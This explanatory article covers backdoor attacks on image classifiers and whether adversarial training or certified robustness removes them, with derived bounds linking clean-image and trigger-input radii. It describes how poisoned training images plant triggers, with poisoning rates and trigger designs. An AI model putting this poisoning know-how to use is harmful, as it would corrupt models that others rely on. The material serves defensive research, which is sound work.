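# Robustness-radius defences against backdoors in image classifiers: when they remove a backdoor and when trigger inputs stay near the decision boundary

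## What are backdoors and robustness radii, and why were they connected?

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns each image one class, such as "ship" or "stop sign", from a fixed list. A backdoor is a rule the network learned in training that makes it output a class chosen by an attacker, the target class, whenever an image has a certain pattern or distortion, the trigger. A trigger input is an image from any class other than the target with the trigger applied. A clean input is an image without the trigger, and a backdoored classifier does about as well on clean inputs as one without a backdoor.

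Some defences against backdoors come from research on adversarial examples, which are images with very small changes computed to make a classifier err. Researchers in that field measure an image's robustness radius, which is its distance from the nearest point that the model classifies differently, and they have training methods that enlarge it. Researchers hoped that a model with larger radii would also stop responding to triggers.

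### How poisoned images create a backdoor

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack and the usual way of carrying it out. The attacker stamps the trigger on copies of randomly chosen training images, gives the copies the label they want, adds them to the training set, and retrains the network. With handwritten digits and a single bright corner pixel as the trigger, the error on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, while more than 99.9% of trigger inputs were classified as the attacker's digit. An owner who checks accuracy on held-out images won't notice the backdoor, because none of those images has the trigger. The paper also describes a traffic-sign detector that classified over 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a yellow square the size of a Post-it note on them.

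CIFAR-10, the most common test collection in this field, has 50,000 training images in ten classes. Each image is 32×32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) repeated the original attack on CIFAR-10 with a 3×3 black-and-white pattern in one corner, which overwrites 27 of those numbers. If the target class is "bird", the attacker pastes the pattern into the corner of 75 pictures of ships, dogs and so on, and labels them all "bird". The paper found that these 75 images, 0.15% of the training set, are enough to create the backdoor. Training adjusts the network until its outputs fit the labels. Nothing in a picture of a ship supports the label "bird" except the corner pattern, so the network learns to treat the pattern as strong evidence for "bird", even in images it wasn't trained on.

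Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks*, distinguish two broad types of trigger. Patches replace a small region of the image, while whole-image triggers slightly alter nearly every pixel. A patch produces the image (1 − m)·x + m·p, with multiplication done pixel by pixel, where x is the clean image, p is the pattern and m is a mask that is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere.

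An overlay, or blended trigger, mixes a second picture p faintly into the whole image x, giving (1 − α)·x + α·p with α around 0.1. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) achieved a success rate above 90% with a pattern trigger, using about 50 poisoned images among some 600,000 training faces. Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, instead added a sine wave, which appears as faint vertical stripes. On 32×32 traffic signs, the wave ran through six cycles across the width and shifted each colour value by at most 20 levels out of 255.

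A warping trigger moves an image's existing pixels without adding any content. *WaNet* (Nguyen and Tran, 2021) draws random displacements on a coarse 4×4 grid, smooths them over the image, and shifts the pixels accordingly. When people tried to tell altered images from untouched ones, they were wrong 28% of the time with warped images and less than 8% of the time with each of four older triggers.

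Attacks also differ in how the poisoned images are labelled. The attacks by Gu and colleagues are dirty-label, meaning that the labels are wrong, as when a picture of a ship is labelled "bird". This makes the trigger easy to learn, but anyone who looks through the data can spot the mismatch, a weakness that *Checkerboard* (2026) also notes. In a clean-label attack, the poisoned images already belong to the target class, and the attacker adds only the trigger.

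Clean-label poisoning is harder because a network can recognise a bird by its own features and need not rely on the corner pattern. When Turner and colleagues added the pattern without distorting the images, poisoning even a quarter of the target class raised the success rate above 50% for only one of the ten classes. They then distorted the bird pictures slightly before adding the pattern, which made the birds hard to recognise and the pattern the easier cue. With that change, 75 poisoned images were enough to pass 50% for half the classes. Barni and colleagues did not distort their images and needed to poison more of them. On handwritten digits, their attack weakened rapidly when they poisoned less than 20% of the target class. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 183 defence papers and found that few of them consider clean-label attacks.

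### Measuring distance between images

Let δ be the list of 3,072 differences between a trigger input and the clean image it came from. The trigger length is the size of δ, and it depends on the norm, which is the rule for turning a list of differences into one number. The L∞ norm is the largest single difference. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences.

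The L∞ and L2 norms can rank the same triggers in opposite order. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the 3×3 black-and-white patch on a mid-grey corner changes 27 values by 0.5 each, so its L∞ length is 0.5 and its L2 length is about 2.6. The sine wave of Barni and colleagues changes no value by more than 20/255, so its L∞ length is about 0.08, but it changes most of the image and its L2 length is about 3.1. The patch is therefore about six times as long as the wave in L∞ but somewhat shorter in L2. A warp has no fixed length, because shifting pixels changes almost nothing in plain sky and a lot along a sharp edge.

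The robustness radius uses the same norms. For a classifier f and an image x it is

r(x) = min { ‖δ‖ : f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) },

the size of the smallest change that alters the model's output. The set of points where the output switches from one class to another is the decision boundary, so r(x) is the distance from x to that boundary. The formula does not mention the true label. A misclassified image has a radius as well, and so does a trigger input.

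Computing r(x) exactly is intractable for modern networks (Yan and Weng, 2025, *RAT*), so researchers estimate it by attacking the model. They search for a change to the input that flips the output, then try to shrink that change, for instance by binary search along a fixed direction. The size of the smallest change they find is an upper bound on r(x). A better attack might find a smaller change, so a weak attack can make a model look more robust than it is.

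A certified radius errs on the safe side. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, build a new classifier g out of an existing one. To classify x, g adds Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to x many times over and returns the class that the old classifier outputs most often. If the top class comes up with probability p₁ and the runner-up with probability p₂, then no change with an L2 norm below

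R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the output of g, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1, R is about 0.64. The true radius of g may be larger, but it can't be smaller. The guarantee covers g only, and the original classifier gets none. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers on 49% of test images against changes of L2 norm below 0.5.

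### Adversarial training

The standard way to enlarge the radius is adversarial training, in which the network trains on images altered so as to raise its loss, the number that measures how badly its output fits the label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

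Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the label of image x, L for the loss and E for the average over the training data. The perturbation budget ε is the largest change allowed. The inner problem is to find the most damaging change within the budget, and the outer problem is to find weights that keep the loss low despite that change.

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the usual method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which climbs towards higher loss in small steps:

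x_new = Π( x_old + s · sign(∇ₓL) ).

Take the L∞ norm with a budget of 8/255 and a step s of 2/255. One round of training then goes as follows.

1. Start from the training image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient ∇ₓL, which gives, for each of the 3,072 colour values, whether raising that value would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by 2 levels (out of 255) in the direction that raises the loss.
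4. Project, which is the operation Π: return any value that has strayed more than 8 levels from the original to the edge of the budget. If a value began at 100 and the last step took it to 109, it goes back to 108.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several times, then update the weights so that the network gives the altered image its original label.

The fast gradient sign method, an older variant that needs less computation, uses the whole budget in a single step. Under the L2 norm, projection scales the whole change down until its length fits the budget.

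Adversarial training increases the robustness radius. For a standard 18-layer network, Yan and Weng estimated a median L∞ radius of 0.0009 on correctly classified images after ordinary training and 0.0033 after adversarial training with a budget of 0.001. The median for misclassified images also rose, from 0.00017 to 0.00049. Adversarial training made the model's outputs more stable whether or not they were correct, which matters when an attacker has chosen some of the training labels.

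### What the defender has, and how to score the result

Defenders face one of two situations. In the first, they have a training set that may contain poisoned images, and they train a model from scratch. They control the training but don't know which images are poisoned, so they may train on the attacker's labels. In the second, they receive a finished model that may already have a backdoor. Nguyen and Tran assume this threat, with an attacker who runs the whole training and delivers the model. The defender then tries to repair the model, usually with a small set of clean images, a process called purification. Those images have correct labels, but none of them contains the trigger, so the defender has to guess what kind of change would activate the backdoor. Nearly 60% of the defences that Abad and colleagues reviewed work on finished models, and 33% act during training. *BackdoorBench* (Wu,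 Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, gave several repair methods a clean set of 5% of the training data, which is 2,500 images on CIFAR-10.

Three scores describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of clean inputs that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trigger inputs that it puts in the target class. Recovered accuracy is the share of trigger inputs that it puts in their true class; Wu and colleagues call this robust accuracy. With T(x) for image x with the trigger applied,

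ASR = Pr[ f(T(x)) = target | y ≠ target ],

recovered accuracy = Pr[ f(T(x)) = y | y ≠ target ].

The condition y ≠ target excludes images that already belong to the target class. Some definitions omit it, including the one in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Without it, a good model with no backdoor would have an ASR of nearly 10% on ten equally common classes.

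A low ASR by itself can mislead. A model that labels every image "cat" has an ASR of zero when the target is "bird". Something similar happens in practice. On CIFAR-100, a harder dataset with 100 classes, Abad and colleagues found that the defences with the lowest ASR against one difficult clean-label attack had reduced clean accuracy to below 10%. Fewer than half of the papers they reviewed report clean accuracy.

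A defence can lower ASR without restoring the true labels of all the trigger inputs it diverts from the target class, because some may land in a third class. For example, if a defence brings ASR down from 100% to 2% with a recovered accuracy of 50%, the remaining 48% of trigger inputs land in a third class. Wu and colleagues found that this share grows from CIFAR-10 to datasets with more classes, and they attributed it to the number of classes. Ordinary error probably accounts for part of it, since without any attack the same network reaches 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but only 58% on Tiny ImageNet, where this share is largest.

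### Why a larger radius looked like a defence

At first the two fields seemed largely unrelated. Gu and colleagues regarded adversarial examples as bugs in models that nobody had tampered with. They expected backdoors to remain after any fix for those bugs, because neural networks are meant to detect particular features of an image and act on them.

A trigger input is a clean image plus a change δ. Adversarial training teaches a model to keep its output the same under every change up to a set size, and a small enough trigger is one of those changes. The defender would not need to know what the trigger looks like, which is a large advantage over methods that have to find it first. *RAB* (2020) proved a version of this idea for smoothed classifiers. If the trigger meets a certain condition, a model trained on poisoned data gives the same answer as one trained on the same data without the triggers.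 Adversarial training offers no such proof. Gao and colleagues returned to it because earlier trials had given disappointing results, including one report that it made backdoors stronger.

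## Where do clean inputs and trigger inputs lie before any defence?

Whether a larger robustness radius can help a backdoored model depends partly on how far clean inputs and trigger inputs lie from the nearest decision boundary. A small pattern can push clean inputs into the target class if they lie close to a boundary. Trigger inputs that lie far from any boundary will stay in the target class under small changes. Researchers have mostly found these two conditions together, though the evidence is stronger for trigger inputs.

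### Clean inputs

Edraki, Karim and colleagues (2020) built 3,460 models for *Odyssey*, roughly half of them with backdoors. They trained the models on handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and CIFAR-10, used 47 trigger patterns and several colour filters, and poisoned 15% to 20% of the training images. For each model, they used an attack called DeepFool to estimate the average L2 distance from clean validation images to the nearest decision boundary.

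DeepFool treats the network's class scores as if they changed in straight lines around the current image. If k̂ is the class the model outputs now and k is some other class, the estimated distance to the boundary between them is

d_k = |f_k(x) − f_k̂(x)| / ‖∇f_k(x) − ∇f_k̂(x)‖₂,

which is the gap between the two scores divided by the fastest rate at which that gap can close. The attack moves the image to the nearest of these estimated boundaries, recomputes the distances there, and repeats until the class changes, which gives an upper bound on the robustness radius.

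When all trigger inputs went to a single target class, the average distance was lower in the backdoored models on every dataset. The largest drop, from 5.73 to 3.44, was on a set of models that the US standards institute NIST released for a backdoor-detection challenge. The average fell from 1.06 to 0.85 on MNIST and from 0.27 to 0.24 on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 it fell by less than 3%, from 0.918 to 0.894. Edraki and colleagues don't report the spread around these averages, so the CIFAR-10 figure is weak evidence by itself.

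The drop also depends on how the attacker assigns labels. In models where each true class had its own target class, the average distance on CIFAR-10 rose to 0.974, higher than in models without a backdoor. The same reversal occurred on Fashion-MNIST. Edraki and colleagues suspect that the poisoned images in these models act like a regulariser, a training constraint that keeps the boundary simple.

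The direction of the smallest change that moves an image across the decision boundary was a better sign of a backdoor than the size of that change. These changes were more alike across images in backdoored models than in models without a backdoor, as if one direction worked for most images. Edraki and colleagues used this similarity to build a detector. They computed a single shared change from 40 clean images per class, added it to the remaining validation images, and flagged the model if the model then misclassified more than half of them. The detector separated CIFAR-10 models with and without backdoors with 98.7% accuracy, even though the average distance to the boundary barely differs between the two groups.

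*Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025) makes a narrower claim about only the target class. Backdoor training tends to pull that class's boundary towards the clean data, so moving images into the target class takes a smaller change to the network's internal features than moving them into other classes. The average distance from clean images to their nearest boundary can easily hide this, because that boundary often belongs to another class. Some repair methods use a similar quantity, the class distance, as a training goal.

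Another way to see the boundary is to draw it, as Su, Zhang and colleagues (2024) did in *Model X-ray*. They took three randomly chosen clean images, which define a plane through the space of all images. They used the model to classify a grid of 100 × 100 points on that plane and coloured each point by its class. Then they measured how much of the map belonged to the classes of the three images, and averaged over 20 such maps per model.

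In most backdoored models, the regions around the clean images had shrunk and the target class had spread around them. The target class took up as much as 80% to 90% of the map on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class subset of ImageNet. To test how reliably this difference separates backdoored models from clean ones, Su and colleagues trained 20 models without a backdoor and 20 for each of seven attacks, on each of four datasets. They measured separation by the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. The area of the clean regions gave an average score of 0.89 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.94 and 0.98 on the other three datasets. On CIFAR-10, the score was 1 for a simple patch with one target class for all images, but fell to 0.75 when ten source classes had ten different targets.

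These maps add to the *Odyssey* averages by suggesting which class takes over the lost space, but they don't measure the robustness radius. They extend far beyond the three images, so much of their area is made up of points that don't look like real photographs, and a region can lose area at its far edge without its boundary getting any closer to the image.

### Trigger inputs under random noise

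*Backdoor Smoothing* (Grosse, Lee and colleagues, 2020) found that trigger inputs lie in stable regions, where the classifier mostly gives nearby inputs the same label. For example, when a few corner pixels cause an image of a ship to be labelled "bird", slightly altered copies of that image are mostly labelled "bird" too, even though they still look almost entirely like ships.

They added Gaussian noise to an image 250 times, recorded the share p_k of the noisy copies that the model put in each class k, and computed the entropy

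W = −Σ p_k log p_k.

W is 0 if all the copies stay in one class and 0.69 if they split evenly between two, so a low value means the model's output is steady around the image. On Fashion-MNIST, W was much lower for images with the trigger than for clean images. A similar patch that was absent from training did not have this effect.

The steadiness also tended to be greater when the network had learned the trigger better. The correlation between average W and the trigger's success was −0.77 across 17 CIFAR-10 networks and −0.58 across 79 combinations of trigger and target class on Fashion-MNIST. On both datasets, a statistical test on W distinguished active triggers from unused patterns almost perfectly.

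The experiments have two limitations. Grosse and colleagues used only patches in the lower right corner, and they stopped training their CIFAR-10 networks early, at about 60% clean accuracy, to rule out overfitting. A network that is unsure about clean images will give unsteady outputs around them anyway, which widens the contrast with trigger inputs. A low W also does not prove that a model has a backdoor. Grosse and colleagues found patterns that send every image to one class even in trained models without a backdoor, and these patterns produced the same steadiness.

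In *MDTD*, Rajabi, Niu and colleagues (2023) used noise to approximate the certified radius, a distance that Cohen and colleagues defined for smoothed classifiers. They did this for 200 clean images and 200 trigger inputs for each of six triggers on five datasets: the two CIFAR sets, traffic signs (GTSRB), house numbers (SVHN) and flowers (Flowers102). The average radii were as follows.

| Dataset | Clean | White square | Blended picture | Coffee mug | Coloured square | Watermark | Near-invisible pattern |
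|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 0.875 | 0.308 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.005 | 0.657 | 0.103 | 0.880 | 0.759 | 0.893 | 0.596 |
| GTSRB | 0.308 | 0.663 | 0.749 | 0.882 | 0.857 | 0.499 | 0.239 |
| SVHN | 0.255 | 0.727 | 0.651 | 0.887 | 0.879 | 0.882 | 0.893 |
| Flowers102 | 0.038 | 0.189 | 0.634 | 0.875 | 0.893 | 0.893 | 0.269 |

Trigger inputs have the larger average in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but the sizes of the gaps need more cautious interpretation. The value 0.893 appears seven times, with almost no variation between images, which suggests that every noisy copy kept its class and the radius reached the largest value the method could report. The clean CIFAR-10 average of 0.015 probably reflects the network's sensitivity to noise more than the distance to the decision boundary. An ordinary network performs poorly under Gaussian noise, and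 the certified radius drops to zero once the noisy copies no longer agree on a class, even if the nearest boundary is some distance away.

The rate at which random noise changes an image's predicted class determines the image's distance from the decision boundary only when the boundary is flat. In that case, Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ carries an image at distance d across the boundary with probability Φ(−d/σ), which is 16% when d equals σ and about 0.1% when d is three times σ. Real boundaries are curved, and random noise rarely points along the one narrow direction in which a boundary might be close. An image can therefore keep its predicted class under noise and still be easy to move across the boundary with a change in that direction.

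The later *RPP* (2026) uses this steadiness to detect poisoned images, whose predicted probabilities shift little under random noise, and gives a condition under which detection is guaranteed. In that paper, the contrast between clean and poisoned images held across training sets with very unequal class sizes.

### Trigger inputs under attack

The detector in *MDTD* uses an adversarial attack, which searches for the well-aimed change that noise tends to miss. It estimates how large a change the attack needs to switch an image's class, and flags images whose estimate is far from the average for 500 clean images. Its score combines the share of trigger inputs it caught with the share of clean inputs it let through, where 1 is perfect. With full access to the CIFAR-10 models, it scored 0.77 to 0.78 on the white square and 0.91 to 0.92 on the blended picture.

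Under noise, the order of these two triggers reversed, with a radius of 0.875 for the square and 0.308 for the blended picture. This is probably because noise spreads over the whole image and does little damage to a patch, whereas an attack can target the patch. The measured distance from a trigger input to the boundary therefore depends partly on the method used, and attack-based estimates are closer to the robustness radius.

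*Burn* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the most direct figures. It reports L2 distances to the decision boundary for 1,000 clean images and 1,000 trigger inputs per attack, measured using DeepFool-style steps. On CIFAR-10, the average distance was 0.571 for clean images. For trigger inputs, it ranged from 0.858, with a hidden pattern that varies from image to image, to 2.812, with a pattern optimised to activate particular neurons. It was 1.116 for a BadNets patch and 1.227 for a blended picture.

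Trigger inputs on CIFAR-10 lie about 1.5 to 5 times as far from the boundary as clean inputs, a much smaller ratio than the noise-based radii suggest. The ratio was higher on datasets with more classes, at 2.4 to 14 on CIFAR-100 and 4 to 10 on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. On all three datasets, all seven attacks gave larger average distances for trigger inputs than for clean ones. These are averages over images, and attacks can overshoot the true distance, but overshoot would create this pattern only if it were much worse for trigger inputs than for clean ones.

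Counting attack steps gives the same ordering. Yin, Wang and colleagues (*Adversarial-Inspired Backdoor Defense via Bridging Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, 2025) poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of six attacks and ran projected gradient descent on the resulting models, in steps of 1/255. Trigger inputs took more steps to change class than clean inputs under all six attacks. Inputs with patches or blended pictures changed class in fewer steps than those with warps or input-dependent triggers. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the strength of the attack, but all six attacks had success rates above 98% and the blended trigger reached 100%, so success rate can't explain the difference.

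A step count gives only an upper bound on an input's distance from the decision boundary. If an image changes class after ten steps, a change of at most 10/255 per colour value was enough, but a more direct path might have been shorter. Clean and trigger inputs also overlap, since some trigger inputs change class after very few steps. Pu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found a similar overlap in *Mellivora Capensis* when they covered random parts of CIFAR-10 images with adversarial patches. Most poisoned images kept steady outputs, but some clean images were just as steady, so Pu and colleagues used the test only to pick out a small number of images that were very probably clean.

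Both 2025 studies also recorded which class the network assigned to each image after an attack pushed it over a decision boundary. Clean inputs in *Burn* scattered fairly evenly over the other classes. Trigger inputs mostly returned to their true class. In one example from Su and colleagues, the network's internal features for a trigger input had a cosine similarity of 0.52 with those for the original clean image, where 1 would mean the same direction. After the attack, the similarity was 0.88.

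Yin and colleagues report that at least 40% of trigger inputs went back to their true class under each of the six attacks. Chance would give about 11%, since there were nine classes to go to. Many trigger inputs could still end up in a wrong class.

Yin and colleagues ranked the training images by step count, adjusted for gradient size, and caught 98% of the poisoned images while wrongly flagging 1.4% of the clean ones. They relabelled each flagged image with the class it had moved to under attack, then retrained the model. Average ASR on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.7% to 0.3%, and clean accuracy fell from 87.0% to about 85%. Using random labels instead gave an ASR of 1.3% and an accuracy of 83.2%. Most of the drop in ASR therefore came from finding the poisoned images and breaking their link to the target class, and the recovered labels added a modest gain.

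### The shortcut account

Clean inputs can lie closer to the boundary and trigger inputs farther from it, even though the two images differ only by a small pattern. The usual explanation is that a backdoor is a shortcut, a short path from every other class into the target class. *Model X-ray* uses this explanation for both positions.

If we gradually add the corner patch from the "bird" backdoor to a picture of a ship, the output might switch from "ship" to "bird" when the patch reaches 20% strength. Along this path, the clean image would be a fifth of the trigger length from the boundary, and the image with the full patch would be four fifths of the trigger length past it. The more weight the network gives the patch, the earlier the output switches, so learning the trigger better brings the boundary closer to the clean image and leaves the trigger input farther past it. This relationship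 can be written as an inequality.

The account also explains why trigger inputs go back to their true class. To push a patched picture of a ship out of "bird", an attack has to overcome the patch, and the smallest change that does so often damages the patch until the network no longer recognises it. The network then classifies the picture from the ship's features, which are still there. Yin and colleagues offer a similar explanation in terms of "backdoor neurons", units that respond to the trigger and stop activating once the attack has disrupted it.

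If the trigger keeps the network's response to an image stable, that response should become unstable once the trigger is gone. *NCCR* (2025) reports this instability under a perturbation of up to 256 levels, which erases the picture. The network's response changed more for trigger inputs than for clean ones, so trigger inputs are robust only until the perturbation destroys the trigger.

Pu and colleagues tried to derive the stability mathematically. They modelled the network as a weighted vote among its training images, in which a training image x_i has weight exp(−2γ‖z − x_i‖²) on the classification of input z, and γ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. A trigger input has many poisoned training images near it, all labelled with the target class, so a small change to the input doesn't change its classification. But the proof holds only if there are nearly as many poisoned images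 as clean ones. They poisoned 5% of the data in their own experiments, and Turner and colleagues needed only 0.15%, so the argument illustrates the idea but doesn't cover realistic attacks.

Another gap is that the two patterns come mostly from different experiments. *Odyssey* and *Model X-ray* compare clean images across models with and without backdoors. *MDTD* and *Burn* compare trigger inputs with clean inputs. The shortcut account connects the two sets of results, and the shared escape direction in *Odyssey* is the best direct sign that such a shortcut exists.

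### Exceptions

Some triggers produce only one of the two patterns. In *Model X-ray*, models with a WaNet warp had larger clean regions than models without a backdoor. Su and colleagues guess that WaNet makes clean inputs more robust. Models with a blended picture escaped one of their two tests, the one that looks for a single class dominating the map, which they explain by suggesting that blending may not create a shortcut. Trigger inputs still followed the usual pattern for both attacks. They took more steps than clean inputs in Yin and colleagues' experiments, and blended pictures also had larger distances in *MDTD* and *Burn*. Trigger inputs lying far from the boundary seems to be the more general pattern, and it doesn't guarantee that clean inputs have moved closer.

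In *MDTD*, the near-invisible pattern on traffic signs gave a smaller average radius than clean images, 0.239 against 0.308. The white square on flowers gave a larger average radius than clean images, but the values varied so much that the detector scored below 0.1 even with full access to the model. Rajabi and colleagues point out that many of the flowers are white, which makes a white square hard to tell from a petal. These two triggers also had the lowest success rates of all thirty, at about 90%. This fits Grosse and colleagues' finding that the output is less steady around a trigger the network has learned less well.

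Poisoning only a small share of the training data may be another exception. Most of these experiments poisoned between 5% and 20% of the data. When Su and colleagues varied the rate in *Model X-ray*, the shrinkage of the clean regions was clearer at higher rates and harder to detect at 1%. Yin and colleagues also found poisoned images harder to separate at 1%. Grosse and colleagues, however, found steady outputs on Fashion-MNIST with only about 250 poisoned images among more than 50,000, but their triggers were all simple patches. Attackers can also deliberately build fragile triggers, so that trigger inputs stay close to the boundary from the start.

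## What does a larger radius guarantee about a trigger input?

If a clean image's robustness radius is larger than the trigger length, the trigger can't change the model's output for that image, but the image with the trigger may still lie very close to the decision boundary. As long as the trigger works, enlarging the clean image's radius reduces the maximum possible distance between the trigger input and the boundary. Both results follow from the definition of the radius and the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route.

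### The two inequalities

Suppose the model correctly classifies an image x as "ship". Let r be the robustness radius of x, t the trigger length in the same norm, and r′ the robustness radius of the trigger input T(x).

Suppose that r is greater than t.

1. By the definition of r, the model outputs "ship" for every image closer to x than r.
2. T(x) lies at distance t, which is less than r, so the model outputs "ship" for it too and the trigger fails.
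3. Now change T(x) further, by an amount s. The new image is at most t + s away from x.
4. If s is less than r − t, then t + s is less than r, and the output is still "ship".

Therefore r′ ≥ r − t.

No stronger guarantee follows from r and t alone. If the trigger moves x straight toward a boundary point at distance r, T(x) is r − t from that point. If the trigger moves x the opposite way, r′ can be as large as r + t. For a backdoor, r − t is the safer assumption, because the attacker trained the model to assign inputs with the trigger to another class.

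Now suppose that the trigger works and the model outputs "bird" for T(x).

1. T(x) can't be closer to x than r, because every image there is a "ship". So t is at least r.
2. Fade the trigger out gradually, which moves the image in a straight line from T(x) back towards x.
3. After a distance of t − r, the image reaches the edge of the region where the output is always "ship". The slightest further fading puts it inside.

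A change barely longer than t − r is therefore enough to move T(x) out of "bird", so r′ ≤ t − r. This means the two radii add up to at most t, the trigger length. In the earlier example of a patch that takes effect at 20% strength, the two radii are at most 0.2t and 0.8t. If a defence raises the clean image's radius to 0.6t and the trigger still works, the trigger input's radius is at most 0.4t.

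This is an upper bound, and r′ may be well below it. If the boundary is flat and the trigger crosses it at an angle θ from the perpendicular, the two L2 radii add up to t·cos θ, which is only half of t at 60 degrees. If r′ is already far below the bound, it need not change when r grows a little.

The inequality also implies a conflict in adversarial training on poisoned data. Because the poisoned images are labelled "bird", this training pushes the model to output "bird" within the budget ε around them, just as it pushes the model to output "ship" within ε around clean ships. The model can do both for an image and its copy with the trigger only if 2ε ≤ t. If ε is larger, the two regions overlap and the model must have a radius smaller than ε around at least one of the images, though the geometry doesn't determine which. A defender who repairs a finished model with correctly labelled clean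 images avoids this conflict, because nothing in that data teaches the model to associate the trigger with "bird".

### A worked example

The 3×3 patch on a mid-grey corner has an L2 length of about 2.6. Gao and colleagues used L2 budgets from 64/255 to 512/255, or about 0.25 to 2.0. We can compare the radii a clean image would have if training had turned the smallest and largest of these budgets into true radii with a radius of 3.0, which is beyond their range.

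| Radius of clean image (r) | Can the trigger still work? | Radius of trigger input (r′) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Yes | At most 2.35, if the trigger works |
| 2.0 | Yes | At most 0.6, if the trigger works |
| 3.0 | No | At least 0.4 |

A radius r of 0.25 guarantees only that the patch fails when it is fainter than about 10% of full strength. The trigger input can still lie more than nine times as far from the boundary as the clean image.

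With r at 2.0, the patch has to fail at any strength below 77%, so if the full patch works, fading it by slightly more than 23% stops it working. That fade moves each of the 27 values back by about 30 levels out of 255. An owner who looked only at the ASR might see no improvement between these two rows, even though the backdoor in the second is much easier to disrupt.

With r at 3.0, the patch fails, but the guaranteed margin around the trigger input is less than a seventh of the clean image's radius. A change of length 0.4 spread evenly over all 3,072 values alters each by less than 2 levels out of 255, too little for anyone to see. An attacker who adds such a change to the patched image might reach the boundary. The nearest boundary may belong to a class other than the target, so the change could also cause an error the attacker didn't want.

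When r is only slightly larger than t, the margin is even smaller. A radius of 2.7 around the clean image guarantees the trigger input a radius of only 0.1. To guarantee the trigger input a radius of 2.0, the clean image would need a radius of 4.6, because its radius must cover the trigger length plus the margin.

If the boundary moves gradually during training, it has to pass through T(x) before the model's answer there can change, and r′ is zero when it does. A defence may succeed long before r reaches 2.6, because the inequality gives only the largest r at which the trigger can still work.

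The length of 2.6 also applies only to a grey background. On a plain black corner, a black-and-white patch with five white pixels changes 15 values by the full range, so the length is about 3.9. A model with a radius of 3.0 around every clean image would be safe from the patch on grey corners but might still fail on black ones.

### Derived, but not measured

Nobody appears to have published measurements of how far trigger inputs are from the decision boundary after a defence enlarges the radius. The squeeze towards the boundary and the small margin after the trigger fails have been proved mathematically, but how close real trigger inputs come to these limits is unknown.

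Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) come nearest to measuring how far trigger inputs lie from the decision boundary in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*. They found that a small, bounded change to the trigger brought the target class back in repaired models that no longer responded to the original trigger. This would be expected if the trigger inputs lay near the boundary. But success within a fixed limit doesn't measure their distance from the boundary or show whether the repair moved them closer to it.

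Ordinary misclassified images are a poor substitute for trigger inputs. Those that Yan and Weng measured had no trigger, and they lay closer to the decision boundary than correctly classified images both before and after adversarial training. Rajabi and colleagues, among others, found, however, that trigger inputs were farther from the boundary than clean images before any defence.

Researchers could settle this by measuring r, t and r′ on the same images before and after the defence, using one norm and a strong attack. They would need to report trigger inputs classified as the target class separately from those that had returned to their true class, because each of the two inequalities applies to only one of these groups.

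### From one image to the attack success rate

*Shared Adversarial Unlearning* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) extends the argument from one image to a whole dataset. S is the set of changes the defender allows for, such as all changes up to a certain length. The extended argument covers only images whose true class is not the target.

- The backdoor risk is the share of these images that the model puts in the target class once they have the trigger. This is the ASR on the defender's images.
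- The adversarial risk is the share for which at least one change in S makes the model wrong.

The result, their Proposition 1, is that

backdoor risk ≤ adversarial risk,

provided that T(x) − x belongs to S for every image x.

We can prove this one image at a time. If the trigger sends an image x to the target class, the model misclassifies x, because x belongs to another class. The trigger's change to x is in S, so x also counts towards the adversarial risk. The ASR therefore can't exceed the adversarial risk. If changes in S can fool the model on only 120 of 1,000 images, the ASR on those 1,000 images is at most 12% for any trigger whose changes are in S.

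When S contains all changes up to length t, the adversarial risk is the share of images that the model already misclassifies or that have a radius of at most t. The bound is then the first inequality applied to every image. It holds only for the images counted. If the model has overfitted to them, the risk on new images may be higher.

The bound is usually loose because a trigger is one change aimed at one class, whereas the adversarial risk includes changes in every direction and errors into every wrong class. Wei and colleagues saw a large gap between adversarial risk and ASR when they adversarially trained a backdoored model on Tiny ImageNet. A low adversarial risk still guarantees a low ASR, but the trigger may fail even when the adversarial risk is high.

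Two narrower counts give tighter bounds. A defender who knows the target class can count only errors into that class. If the trigger adds the same values to every image, the defender need only find the single shared change in S that causes the most errors. The second count applies to an additive pattern such as the sine wave, but not strictly to a patch. A patch overwrites pixels, so the change it makes, m·(p − x), depends on the image underneath.

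### Does the trigger fit inside the budget?

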